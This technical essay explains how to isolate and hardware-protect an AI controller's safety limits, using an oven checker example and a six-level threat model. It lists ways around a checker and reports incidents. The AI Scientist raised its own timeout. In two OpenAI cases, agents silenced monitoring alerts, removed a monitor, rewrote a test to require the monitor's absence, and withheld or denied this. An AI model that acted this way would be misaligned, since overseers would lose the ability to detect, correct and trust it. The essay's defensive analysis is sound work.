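# Software isolation and hardware protection of an AI controller's safety limits

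## What a safety limit is and who could change it

A safety limit is a stored value or rule that restricts what an automated system may command. Examples are the highest temperature an oven may reach, the largest dose an infusion pump may deliver, and the folders an AI coding agent may write to. The controller is the program or AI model that chooses the commands. The limit is often stored as data on the same machine that runs the controller. Whether the controller can change it then depends on how engineers have set up the memory, permissions and wiring.

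Software isolation places the limit in a different program or virtual machine from the controller. Hardware protection uses circuits in the processor, or a second device, to block changes to the limit. Many of these techniques come from work on shared computers, where designers had to keep one user's programs from accessing another's data. They apply fairly directly to controllers, because a controller that might change its own limit poses much the same problem as a malicious user with a legitimate account.

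### One command, from controller to heater

In an oven that dries coated parts, for example, a controller reads the temperature every ten seconds and sets the heater's power, and a stored limit sets the chamber's maximum temperature at 180 °C. The controller could be a hand-written routine, a program that learned from past batches, or an AI agent told to finish the batches sooner. Parts dry faster at 200 °C, so raising the limit to 200 °C would improve the controller's results. A program or circuit between the controller and the heater, called the checker, compares each command with the limit before the command takes effect.

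Suppose that full power warms the chamber by 5 °C in ten seconds, and that the chamber now stands at 176 °C. The sensor's circuit writes 176 into memory. The controller reads the number and requests full power. The checker receives the request, works out where the chamber would stand at the next reading, and applies one rule:

temperature now + expected rise ≤ limit

Here 176 + 5 = 181, which is more than 180, so the checker discards the request and sends zero power. With 200 stored in place of 180, the same request passes. (A real checker would also need a margin for the heat left in the element, which keeps flowing after the current stops.)

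Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes its general form, in which an unverified controller may operate while a trusted monitor checks whether its behaviour stays within a safety envelope, and an assured fallback takes over when it does not. An oven's fallback can be as simple as setting the power to zero, but an aircraft needs a more complex one.

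A person or program trying to heat the chamber to 200 °C could get past the 180 °C limit by attacking any of six places. The most obvious is the stored value, which could be changed from 180 to 200. If a rule protects the value, such as a file permission or a read-only mark on its memory, an attacker can change the rule first and then the value. An attacker can also edit the checker's code so that the comparison always passes, or subtract 20 °C from each sensor reading so that a chamber at 200 °C appears to be at 180 °C. If the controller can write directly to the heater's power circuit, it can bypass the checker. Finally, the owners need a route for authorised changes, since another coating may call for 200 °C, and whoever can use or imitate that route can raise the limit and leave a valid record of the change.

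Altering the checker's code, falsifying the sensor reading or bypassing the checker can let the chamber reach 200 °C while the stored limit remains 180 °C. An inspector who checked only the stored limit would find nothing wrong.

### Address spaces, privilege and trust

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. Its address space is the set of memory addresses it can try to read or write. On most general-purpose computers, a circuit in the processor called the memory management unit translates the address into a physical location each time a program accesses memory. It uses a table that belongs to the current process and also records whether the process may read, write or execute at that location. If the address has no entry, or the process tries to write where the entry forbids it, the processor stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel, the core of the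 operating system, which often ends the process.

None of this helps by default if the limit is in the controller's own address space, where one ordinary instruction can replace 180 with 200. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, make this problem central to their case for moving controls out of AI agents. They note that a Python program can replace a guardrail running inside it by assigning a new entry in its table of loaded modules, and conclude that a system can, by construction, reach any control in its own address space.

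That claim is a little too strong, and the two people behind it work for the company that built the alternative. *Isolation*, a lecture from Stanford's computer security course, covers software fault isolation, in which a compiler inserts a guard before every instruction that loads, stores or jumps. Two pieces of code can then share an address space without accessing each other's memory. But someone has to build the controller that way and check the guards when the code loads, so the claim holds for an ordinary controller in Python or C.

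A checker in its own process gets a different table from the controller's. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-39 Mappings* reproduces the entry on process isolation from the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to that entry, each process has a distinct address space, and one process cannot modify the executing code of another. The controller and the checker can both use address 5000, but their tables map it to different physical memory.

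The kernel fills in those tables. The processor runs code at different privilege levels, and only code at a high level may change the tables. On common PC processors, applications run in "ring 3" and the kernel in "ring 0". An ordinary process uses the kernel's services by making a system call, which causes the processor to raise the privilege level and run the kernel's own code from a fixed entry point.

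This protection is what NIST calls hierarchical. A kernel protects itself from the applications above it, but the applications do not need to protect themselves from the kernel, and in practice they mostly could not. A checker in its own process is therefore safe from the controller only as long as the kernel is sound.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the limit to hold. For the oven, that means the checker, the kernel, the memory management unit, the sensor, the heater's power circuit and the arrangements for authorised changes. These parts are called "trusted" because the limit depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. In its catalogue, NIST conservatively assumes that a compound component is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part.

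The same catalogue warns against circular dependence, in which a more trustworthy component relies on a less trustworthy one. Both then belong in the lower class. A designer could easily make this mistake with the oven. To avoid connecting the sensor to the checker, the designer might have the controller report the temperature along with its request. Even a well-written checker would then be no more trustworthy than the controller.

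### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the standard account of what a checker must be. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Commercial systems of the time had controls, but their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls contained accidents and errors. Anderson's panel was concerned with a user with legitimate access who writes programs to seize the machine. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to data, a device or another program against a list of authorised references. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing.

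In the oven, the stored value, the rule that protects it and the checker's code must all be tamper-proof. According to the Stanford lecture, it must also be impossible to kill the monitor, or else the monitored process must die with it. The oven's equivalent is a heater that gets power only while the checker is running and responding. This design is fail-closed, meaning it refuses the command when the checker is missing, unreachable or in error.

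"Always invoked" means that every heater command passes through the checker, including those from the start-up routine and the maintenance screen. Anderson allowed exceptions, but programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. Even if nobody intended it, a maintenance routine that writes straight to the power circuit is part of the trusted computing base.

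The mechanism needs to be small because, without complete analysis, nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly in all cases. The oven's comparison fits on a page, and an engineer could test it at every degree and every power setting. The software beneath it is harder to analyse. Anderson's example was the HIS 635, a computer with a bounds register, a circuit that kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. Programs still needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the bounds check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system was counted as part of the monitor, its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. An oven checker that runs as a process on a general-purpose operating system today has much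 the same problem, because its small comparison depends on a large kernel.

The three requirements still appear almost word for word in NIST's current catalogue, as control AC-25. But csf.tools' *AC-25* lists no baseline that includes it, not even the one for high-impact systems, so an organisation can meet every baseline without having a reference monitor.

Anderson also stated that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, physical security and protected communications are in place, and the hardware works. Two of the oven's six weak places therefore fall outside it. If a sensor reading is falsified, even a perfect monitor compares the wrong number with the right limit. An attacker who uses an engineer's stolen password can make a change that counts as authorised. Anderson thought that faulty hardware had little effect on security beyond a few isolated incidents,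 but this is no longer a safe assumption because attackers can now use software to cause memory faults.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an analysis of AI agents as operating systems, explains why a safety limit written into an AI controller's prompt, the text that instructs the model, cannot serve as a reference monitor. A sentence forbidding temperatures above 180 °C reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it is supposed to control, and that data can override it, however careful the wording or the training. According to the same analysis, the check must be outside the model and cover every path, and a second AI model acting as checker would still receive text that the agent controls. A check that compares two numbers avoids the problem of agent-controlled text, provided that neither number comes from the agent.

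### Six levels of threat

How much protection the limit needs depends on what could interfere with it. The six levels below rank the possibilities by how much of the system each one reaches. The ranking is a working tool for comparing protections, and no standards body defines it.

1. An accidental write, caused by a bug or fault in the controller. The controller keeps a table of target temperatures for different coatings, and an indexing error puts one of them, 200, into the next memory cell, which happens to hold the limit.
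2. A deliberate edit, made with permissions that the controller already has. The owners let the controller write to a settings file so that it can save its tuning constants. The same file holds the maximum temperature, and the controller changes it to 200.
3. Arbitrary code running inside the controller's own process. A malformed network message exploits a flaw in the controller, and the attacker's instructions overwrite the comparison that the controller performs on itself.
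4. Control of the operating system kernel. Code that has reached the kernel marks the checker's memory as writable and stores 200 there, or writes to the heater's power circuit directly.
5. Control of the hypervisor (the program that runs several operating systems on one machine), of the firmware, or of a device that writes memory directly; or hardware faults induced by software. A compromised network card writes 200 over the limit without using the processor's tables at all.
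6. Physical access, or a person with access or authority who acts for the controller. A technician moves the sensor to a cooler corner of the oven, or an engineer approves 200 °C because the controller has supplied a persuasive justification.

The edit at level 2 breaks no technical rule, and researchers have recorded AI agents weakening safeguards in comparable ways. Level 3 is hardly an attack for a coding agent either, since its job is to run code it chooses. A designer who puts such an agent in charge of the oven should probably assume level 3 from the start.

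The levels measure an attacker's reach, but higher-level attacks are not always harder. An unprivileged program can attempt some of the memory faults at level 5, and persuading a tired engineer may be the easiest attack. Level 6 also does not include every ability from the lower levels, since the engineer who can approve a new limit may be unable to alter the kernel.

Security designs tend to cover this range only up to a certain level. According to the Stanford lecture, hypervisors rest on the assumption that malicious software can infect an operating system inside a virtual machine but cannot escape from that machine. The barrier is therefore meant to withstand level 4, but not a compromised hypervisor. Dobrin and Chmiel's design assumes a trustworthy host and does not prevent misuse of the operator's signing key, so it is aimed at the first three levels.

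### Who can rewrite the rules

These protections do not divide cleanly into software and hardware. A checker in a separate process is usually classed as software isolation, but hardware memory management already separates it from the controller, just as it separates any two ordinary processes on a laptop. NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-39(1) Hardware Separation*, counts hardware memory management as hardware-based separation of processes, which it describes as generally less susceptible to compromise than software-based separation.

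Protections differ in who can rewrite the rules that the hardware enforces. In the kernel attack at level 4, the intruding code changes one table entry from read-only to writable and then stores 200. The memory management unit works correctly throughout, enforcing the new rule just as it enforced the old one. The HIS 635 failed in a similar way, because its bounds register was sound but its operating system ran mostly without it. Anderson preferred machines built on descriptors, which are words in memory that define what a program may refer to, and noted that the program making the reference normally cannot reach them.

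If the checker runs in a separate process, the kernel can rewrite its rules. If the checker runs in its own virtual machine, the controller's kernel cannot rewrite them, but the hypervisor can. A hardware lock bit freezes a memory rule until the next reset, which prevents even the kernel from rewriting the checker's rules before then. If the checker runs on a separate device, its rules can be stored in memory that has no connection to the controller's processor. The controller could then change them only through messages or updates that the device accepts.

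## Why an automated controller might change its own limits

The oven's limit can move from 180 °C to 200 °C because of a bug, a misread instruction, outside manipulation of the controller's input, or optimisation that rewards a looser limit. The settings file may look the same in all four cases. Designers still need to tell them apart, because better testing removes bugs but does not stop a controller from raising the limit when its optimisation rewards doing so.

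A bug can lower a limit as easily as raise it. The indexing error that writes a target temperature to the limit's memory cell (threat level 1) could have lowered the limit to 150, and the owners would then have noticed slower drying.

A controller might change its own limit because it misreads an instruction from its owners. Suppose they tell an AI agent to follow the supplier's data sheet for a new coating, and the data sheet gives a curing temperature of 200 °C, which is above the limit. The owners meant the agent to stay within the limit, but it treats the instruction as permission to raise the limit and does so at level 2, by editing a settings file that it is allowed to write to.

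Now suppose that somebody has tampered with the data sheet by adding an instruction for any AI agent to raise the limit first. The agent makes the same edit, but an outsider has caused it. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a demonstration against ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI combined conventional software flaws with a hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session, which is closer to level 3 than to level 2.

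If a controller gains from a looser limit, optimisation could lead it to loosen that limit by any available route, at any level of the system. Unlike a bug, optimisation pushes the limit in one direction, and an engineer can estimate how strongly.

### What twenty degrees are worth

Let T be the chamber's temperature, L the limit, and f(T) the output per hour as the controller's objective counts it. The controller's problem is:

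maximise f(T) subject to T ≤ L

The standard method puts a price λ on the constraint, called its multiplier, and works with the expression

f(T) − λ(T − L), where λ ≥ 0

At the best temperature, the slope of f equals λ. If parts would dry even faster above the 180 °C limit, the controller runs the oven at 180 °C, and λ is the extra output per hour that raising the limit by one degree would allow. If output peaks at 170 °C, the limit does not bind, so λ is zero and raising the limit slightly would not increase output.

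Suppose that λ is 0.5 units an hour per °C, with one unit being one finished part. Moving L from 180 to 200 is then worth about

20 × 0.5 = 10 units an hour

This is approximate because λ is the slope at 180 °C, and returns usually diminish. If the slope fell in a straight line to zero at 220 °C, it would be 0.25 at 200 °C. The average slope between 180 °C and 200 °C would be 0.375, so the gain would be 7.5 units an hour.

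The expected penalty, p·c, counts against the gain, where p is the probability that someone discovers the change and penalises it, and c is the size of the penalty in units of output. Because the gain accumulates by the hour, the two must be compared over a set period. Over an eight-hour shift, a gain of 10 units an hour comes to 80 units. If c = 500, the change is worthwhile at p = 0.1, when the expected penalty is 50 units, but not at p = 0.2, when it is 100 units.

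Both sides of this comparison include only what is in the controller's objective. The owners presumably chose 180 °C because of something that f leaves out, such as the risk of fire, so a high λ may partly measure the gain from ignoring that risk. Similarly, the owners' anger deters the controller only if the objective includes it. If the controller can also silence the alarm that reports changes, it might cut p to 0.02, which would lower the expected penalty to 10 units.

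This calculation applies only to a controller that can reach and represent the limit. A controller can reach the limit if at least one of its available actions changes the stored value or otherwise defeats the check. It can represent the limit if an explicit model or a learned estimate in the controller connects that action with higher output. A hand-written routine that switches the heater on and off can do neither. A conventional optimiser may calculate λ = 0.5 as a by-product and print it, but if heater power is the only thing it can vary, L remains a constant in its equations.

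A controller that learns by trial and error can learn to change its own limit without a written calculation. If an exploratory action overwrites the limit and output rises, training can strengthen that action. An AI agent with access to files may be able to read the line that sets the maximum temperature, infer what a larger number would do, and edit it. Isolation removes the controller's access to the limit, so it works however large λ is.

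### When a rational agent would rewrite its own goal

So far the controller's goal has stayed fixed, but an agent that can edit its own program might also edit its goal. A limit written into the goal would then be no safer than one in a settings file. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that maximises expected utility would edit its goal.

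In this model, a utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the sum of its future scores, giving later steps less weight. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step on. In a parallel version, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule by which it selects actions. The agent can make any of these changes at any time. This overstates what real systems can do, but it means that a proof of restraint also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves.

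The result depends on how the agent values the future. The paper's "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions even after it rewrites itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that rewriting itself will change how it acts.

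Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. A constant score of s per step is then worth s ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10s in total. The agent currently scores 0.6 a step. It could install a utility function that always returns 1, but it would then act carelessly and score only 0.1 a step by the original function.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
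|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites the goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the current step and 0.9 × 1 for the careless future that follows.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general form of each row. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent submits the command, but a realistic agent refrains because its future self would then win fewer games, and it currently values winning. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, so it resembles the bug at level 1 more than an agent with a motive.

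This seems reassuring for the oven only if the limit is part of the goal. Suppose the goal counts a part only if the chamber stayed at or below 180 °C while it dried. A realistic controller would not loosen that rule, because parts made at 200 °C are worth nothing by its present standard. If the goal simply counts parts and the 180 °C limit is in a separate checker, the same controller values a higher limit at about 10 units an hour, because raising the limit serves the goal without changing it.

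The theorem does not cover the second design. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not apply to a chess agent that alters the chessboard program to report a high reward without a win. The same gap affects the first design, because its goal depends on a measured temperature. A controller that can falsify the sensor reading can run the chamber at 200 °C with a reading of 180 °C and still count every part.

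Putting the limit in the goal also has a drawback. According to the paper, a realistic agent will resist if its designers later try to correct a mistake in its original utility function. If the owners had written 200 °C into the goal by mistake, they might have trouble changing it to 180 °C.

This analysis assumes an agent that optimises perfectly and knows what each self-modification would do. Trained models don't meet these assumptions, so the analysis is more useful for identifying which designs create a reason for self-modification than for predicting what a particular model will do.

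### The AI Scientist's time limit

An AI system edited a limit on its own running time in 2024. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the system, which has the same name and uses language models to propose machine learning ideas, test them with experiments and write papers about the results. Sakana AI developed it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system could modify its experiment code, and each run of that code had a time limit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) gives the limit as two hours, with up to four more attempts after an error.

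*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts two cases the developers saw. In one, the system hit its time limit and changed the timeout in its code from two hours to four instead of trying to make the experiment run faster. In the other, it added a command that relaunched the script, which then called itself endlessly and crashed.

Both edits belong at level 2, because the developers had given the system permission to change that code. The timeout edit fits the multiplier account fairly well, since a time limit has a positive λ only when an experiment runs into it. But a language model trained on programmers' code might make the same edit by imitation, because programmers often fix timeout errors by raising the timeout. The relaunching script is weak evidence of careful calculation, given how it ended. The developers call these attempts "sneaky", which suggests an intention that the edits alone cannot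 establish. They say only that the attempts happened occasionally.

### Two OpenAI agents and their monitors

On 20 October 2026, three months after a group of its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that two agents doing coding tasks had weakened its internal monitoring for misbehaviour. According to the company's summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them".

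These monitors differ from the oven's checker. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously. It does not hold up each action for approval, but it can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. Each agent therefore interfered with the means of detecting misconduct, which would lower p in the oven's calculation, but strictly speaking neither raised a limit.

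In the 3 October case, a researcher had asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post there while searching. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio* reports that the work later stalled when the monitor could not save to a database, and that the researcher asked the agent to send the monitor's results elsewhere. Saving them would also have triggered a message. By then, the instruction about Slack was 82 messages old, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*.

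Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes what happened next. The agent first concluded that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent (a second agent to which it had delegated work) agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its position and ordered the alerts off. The subagent emptied the recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but omitted that the alerts had been turned off.

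The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the other case was discovered on 6 October. A user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version while leaving the user's existing tools unchanged. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference code had no monitor, and both agents took that as permission to remove the user's.

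According to Help Net Security, the agents also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. The program's tests would then have failed if anyone had put the monitor back. Astra reported the job as finished without mentioning the monitor, and when the user asked directly, it denied removing the monitor.

Both cases fit level 2. The Sol agent was asked to change one of the monitor's settings and changed others as well, and the Astra agent edited code that the user had asked it to edit. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either agent broke into anything.

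OpenAI says it does not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for why its agents disabled their guardrails. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, the company is testing whether the agents showed "benign overpersistence" or a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring specifically. In the first case, an agent focused on its task does not understand why the monitor matters and removes it like any other obstacle. In the second, being monitored makes the agent more likely to look for a justification to evade it.

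The record gives some support to each explanation. The Sol agent's monitor was blocking the work, and the Astra agent's reference code lacked one, so a merely overzealous agent had a reason to act in both cases. But a subagent had warned one agent, and the other was under an explicit prohibition, so ignorance of the monitor's importance does not easily explain what either did. The Astra agent's denial is harder to interpret. The agent may have been trying to conceal the removal, or it may have described its own work inaccurately, as coding agents also do with unfinished tasks.

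OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activations. A useful pair might be two tasks that are identical except that the obstructing component is a safety monitor in one and an ordinary logging tool in the other. If agents removed both equally often, overpersistence would be the better explanation. The agents' written reasoning alone cannot settle the question, because the reason an agent gives may not be the actual cause. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI acknowledged at Astra's launch that this model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

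Two cases also give little indication of how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI has seen several other agents launch new deployments with monitoring switched off, but the published accounts do not give the total number of launches. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that findings from its own researchers' work may not hold elsewhere. Counting alerts would not give a reliable rate either, because the monitors can flag legitimate activity.

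*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts, drawn from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own coding agents, and found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. The paper's definition of evasion covers any weakening of monitoring or review without the user's permission. This is much broader than removing a safety monitor, so the figure does not measure how often agents would raise an oven's limit.

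Neither OpenAI run stopped automatically, and neither case was rated severe enough to alert the company's security team immediately. OpenAI has since specifically instructed Auto-Review, the reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding tool Codex, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to terminate any workload without an adequate written case for how it is monitored, which would be a fail-closed rule. The monitor for Codex itself was already harder to switch off because, according to SMARTmania, it runs in the service that processes the model's requests, where the agent cannot reach it.

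## Keeping the limits in a separate program

Suppose the oven's controller is a Python program that calls a checking function before each command. At threat level 3, hostile code in the same process can change the limit, replace the function with one that always approves, or write to the heater without calling the function. Marking the limit's memory as read-only would stop the accidental write at level 1, but code at level 3 could undo this, because a Linux process can ordinarily use a system call to make its own memory writable again.

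An AI agent can also get past such a check without attacking it. Dobrin and Chmiel describe Galileo Agent Control, a tool whose checks run inside the agent's process. Developers attach a check to each function they want to control, and the check raises an error if a policy forbids the action. Functions without a check run freely. According to Dobrin and Chmiel, Galileo's own launch material describes an agent that avoided a check on its output by taking the action through a different tool. Dobrin and Chmiel have a competing product, but the weakness follows from the design, because the agent's own code determines whether the check runs.

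### From request to heater

The alternative is to run the checker as a separate program with its own address space. With the chamber at 170 °C, a request for full power then goes through four steps:

1. The controller sends the checker a message asking for full power for the next ten seconds.
2. The checker reads the sensor itself, adds the expected rise of 5 °C, and compares the result, 175, with its own copy of the limit, 180.
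3. Because 175 is below the limit, the checker writes an approval containing the command, an expiry time and a number that it will never use again. It signs the approval and sends it back.
4. The controller passes the approval to the heater's driver, the program that operates the power circuit. The driver verifies the signature, the expiry time and the number, and then switches on the power.

To sign the approval, the checker computes a value from the text and a private key. The driver uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The controller can therefore carry the approval but cannot usefully alter it. If it changed 10% power to full power, the signature would no longer match. (If the checker operates the heater itself, nobody else carries the approval and the signature is unnecessary.)

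The expiry time and the one-time number prevent the controller from reusing an approval. Without them, it could save the approval it received at 170 °C and present it again at 176 °C, and the chamber would reach 181 °C. The checker must also copy each message into its own memory before examining it. If the message stayed in memory shared by the two programs, the controller could ask for 10% power, wait for the comparison, and then change the request to full power before the checker signed it.

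Code running inside the controller can still send the checker any message, but it cannot write to the checker's memory. The best target for an attack is probably the part of the checker that reads messages, since a flaw there could let a malformed message take over the checker. Using short messages in a fixed format reduces this risk. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote their checker in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors that such attacks exploit, and turned off the feature that lets programmers bypass the compiler's memory-safety rules.

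### Accounts, files and kernel rules

The checker needs its own user account, because two programs running under the same account are poorly separated even if they have separate address spaces. On Linux, under common settings, a process can use a debugging interface called ptrace to read and change the memory of other processes under the same account, and it can also shut those processes down.

File permissions then protect the stored limit and the heater. The kernel records who owns each file and what other accounts may do with it. On the oven, the checker's account owns both the file that stores the limit of 180 and the heater's device file, which programs use to reach the power circuit. The controller's account may read the limit but not change it, and may not open the device file. It must also be unable to become root, the administrator account, which can override these permissions.

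The controller may still be able to change a limit stored in a read-only file. On Linux, the right to delete or rename a file depends on the permissions of the folder that contains it. If the controller can write to that folder, it can usually delete the read-only file and put 200 in a new file with the same name. It may also still be able to write to the original file if it opened the file for writing before the owners made it read-only, because the kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file.

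GitLab, which hosts software projects, had a similar problem with the sandbox (a restricted environment) in which it runs AI agents. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* shows that the sandbox's settings file was in a folder where the agent could write. GitLab moved the file to a separate folder and explicitly denied the agent write access to it. Whether an agent could have loosened a sandbox that was already running depends on when the sandbox read its settings, but there was no good reason to let the agent change the file.

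Linux can also restrict a process beyond the ordinary permissions of its account. One way to do this is Landlock, which lets a process give up some of its own rights. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), a program first lists the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing to files, and adds rules for any exceptions. It then gives up the ability to gain privileges by starting other programs and applies these rules to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses every action of the listed kinds unless a rule allows it.

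For the oven, a small launcher would do this and then start the controller, which would inherit the restrictions. The controller cannot then use Landlock to remove them, because Landlock only allows a process to add more. Any process the controller starts has the same restrictions. Landlock also prevents a restricted process from using ptrace on a less restricted one, and it can be set to block the signals that would shut the checker down.

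According to Salaün, Landlock's permission to write to a folder extends to the files beneath it, so a controller with that permission for its working folder could still change a limit stored there. Older versions of Landlock restricted only the thread that applied the restrictions and any children it created afterward. A controller that restricted itself after starting several threads would have left the others unrestricted.

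Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters the system calls that a process makes. For instance, a filter could forbid the controller from loading kernel modules. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter can examine only the direct arguments of a call and cannot follow a pointer to other memory. A program that opens a file supplies a pointer to the file's name, so the filter cannot distinguish the limit's file from any other. The restriction exists because the controller could otherwise change the name after the filter had approved it. Seccomp, which "isn't a sandbox" according to the same documentation, is useful mainly for reducing the amount of kernel code that a hostile process can reach.

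Landlock is one of a group of features called Linux security modules. Just before a sensitive operation such as opening a file, the kernel calls these modules through hooks in its code, and any of them can block the operation. Two older modules, SELinux and AppArmor, enforce rules that an administrator sets for the machine, so they do not depend on each program restricting itself.

Some products for AI agents combine these features. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate an AI agent* (2026) describes OpenShell, which runs the agent under an unprivileged account, uses Landlock to enforce lists of read-only and writable paths, and blocks dangerous system calls with seccomp. The file rules stay fixed until someone destroys the sandbox and creates another. NVIDIA claims that no instruction to the agent can override them. This is plausible because the agent's instructions have no effect on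 the kernel's file-access checks. The claim does not cover an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel.

### Four properties of a separate checker

Dobrin and Chmiel's product, the Unfireable Safety Kernel, is a checker for AI agents and for programs that modify themselves. Despite its name, it runs as an ordinary process on top of the operating system's kernel. They argue that a checker needs four properties, each of which closes a different way around it:

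1. Process separation. The controller can read the checker's interface but cannot write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data.
2. A check before the action, on the only available path. The controller has no way to act without the check, so it cannot simply decline to ask.
3. Fail-closed behaviour. If the checker is unreachable, returns an error or sends an answer whose signature does not verify, the action does not happen. The controller also refuses to start without a working checker, and stops acting if it loses contact for too long.
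4. Signed evidence held outside. Every allowed action adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify, and the signatures on the log include one made with a key that the checker does not hold.

Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that none of these is new in computer security. The first two correspond closely to the tamper-proof and always-invoked requirements of a reference monitor. Signed evidence deals with a different failure, in which a compromised checker approves everything. An outsider with the policy and the log can repeat the decision. If an entry shows an approval for full power at 176 °C under a limit of 180 °C, the outsider knows something is wrong, although the heater has already run by then.

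The second property is the hardest to achieve. In this design, an action passes through four gates before reaching the safety kernel, and any gate can refuse it. The gates are a network gateway, the application's request handler, a hook at each tool call, and a client library that refuses actions locally when the safety kernel has stopped responding. The build fails if a gate is missing, and a background program looks for allowed actions that did not pass through the expected gates.

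At level 3, the four gates do not protect equally well. The hook and the client library appear to run in the same process as the code they control, so hostile code could remove them. The network gateway and the safety kernel would then have to stop the attack. The network gateway would also not detect a program that opened the oven's heater through its device file. The claim that there is only one path therefore depends on the machine's accounts and kernel rules.

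### What the test and the proofs cover

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the safety kernel on a program that proposes and applies changes to its own components. They built an adversary designed to escape control and gave it access to the real mechanism the program uses to modify itself. The adversary could forge and replay approvals, generate its own signing keys, and evade the identifiers that mark protected components.

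The adversary attempted 1,000 modifications. The safety kernel blocked all 704 that targeted the protected core, which included the policy and the safety kernel itself, and allowed the other 296, which were benign. Dobrin and Chmiel then used the operator's kill switch, which should block every modification, and the adversary made 300 more attempts. The safety kernel blocked them all, including 91 benign ones.

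The 704 refusals are weaker evidence than the number suggests. The paper gives the same reason for all of them, that changes to the core need a signed approval, so many of the attempts may have tested much the same rule. A separate campaign of 6,240 requests was more varied, including forged approvals, approvals reused for a different purpose, and attempts to substitute a different trusted key. None succeeded. Dobrin and Chmiel present the results as evidence about the types of attack they tried and do not claim the list is complete.

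The developers also tested their own product, on what they describe as an exact replica of the production system. They used a replica because the real system holds confidential data, which seems sensible. Anyone can rerun the proofs and many of the other tests from the public code, but the containment result rests on the company's records. Dobrin and Chmiel had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live installation.

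The test also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or write to the environment of the policy program, a separate process that holds the rules the owners may need to change. In the oven example, the 180 °C limit would be one of those rules. The test therefore gives little evidence of what would happen if the controller could reach the stored limit.

The proofs cover fail-closed behaviour. Using Z3, a program that checks logical statements, Dobrin and Chmiel proved the following about a model of the gate:

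if the gate lets an action through, and the gate is set to fail closed, then the safety kernel answered "allow" and no communication error occurred

A proof about a model could miss a mistake in the real code, so a second tool, Kani, checked a Rust function in the client library. This function decides whether a new request may go to the safety kernel after earlier requests have failed. It has three inputs: the library's state (normal, blocked after failures, or testing with one request whether the safety kernel has recovered), whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way. Kani showed that the function permits a request only for the intended combinations of these inputs.

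The developers also wrote an ordinary test that tries all 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The proof is sound, but it covers only a very small function. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the signature checks, the log and the policy evaluation but did not prove them correct. In the oven, the proved function would block requests while the checker was known to be down. Comparing 181 with 180 would be part of policy evaluation, so no proof would cover it.

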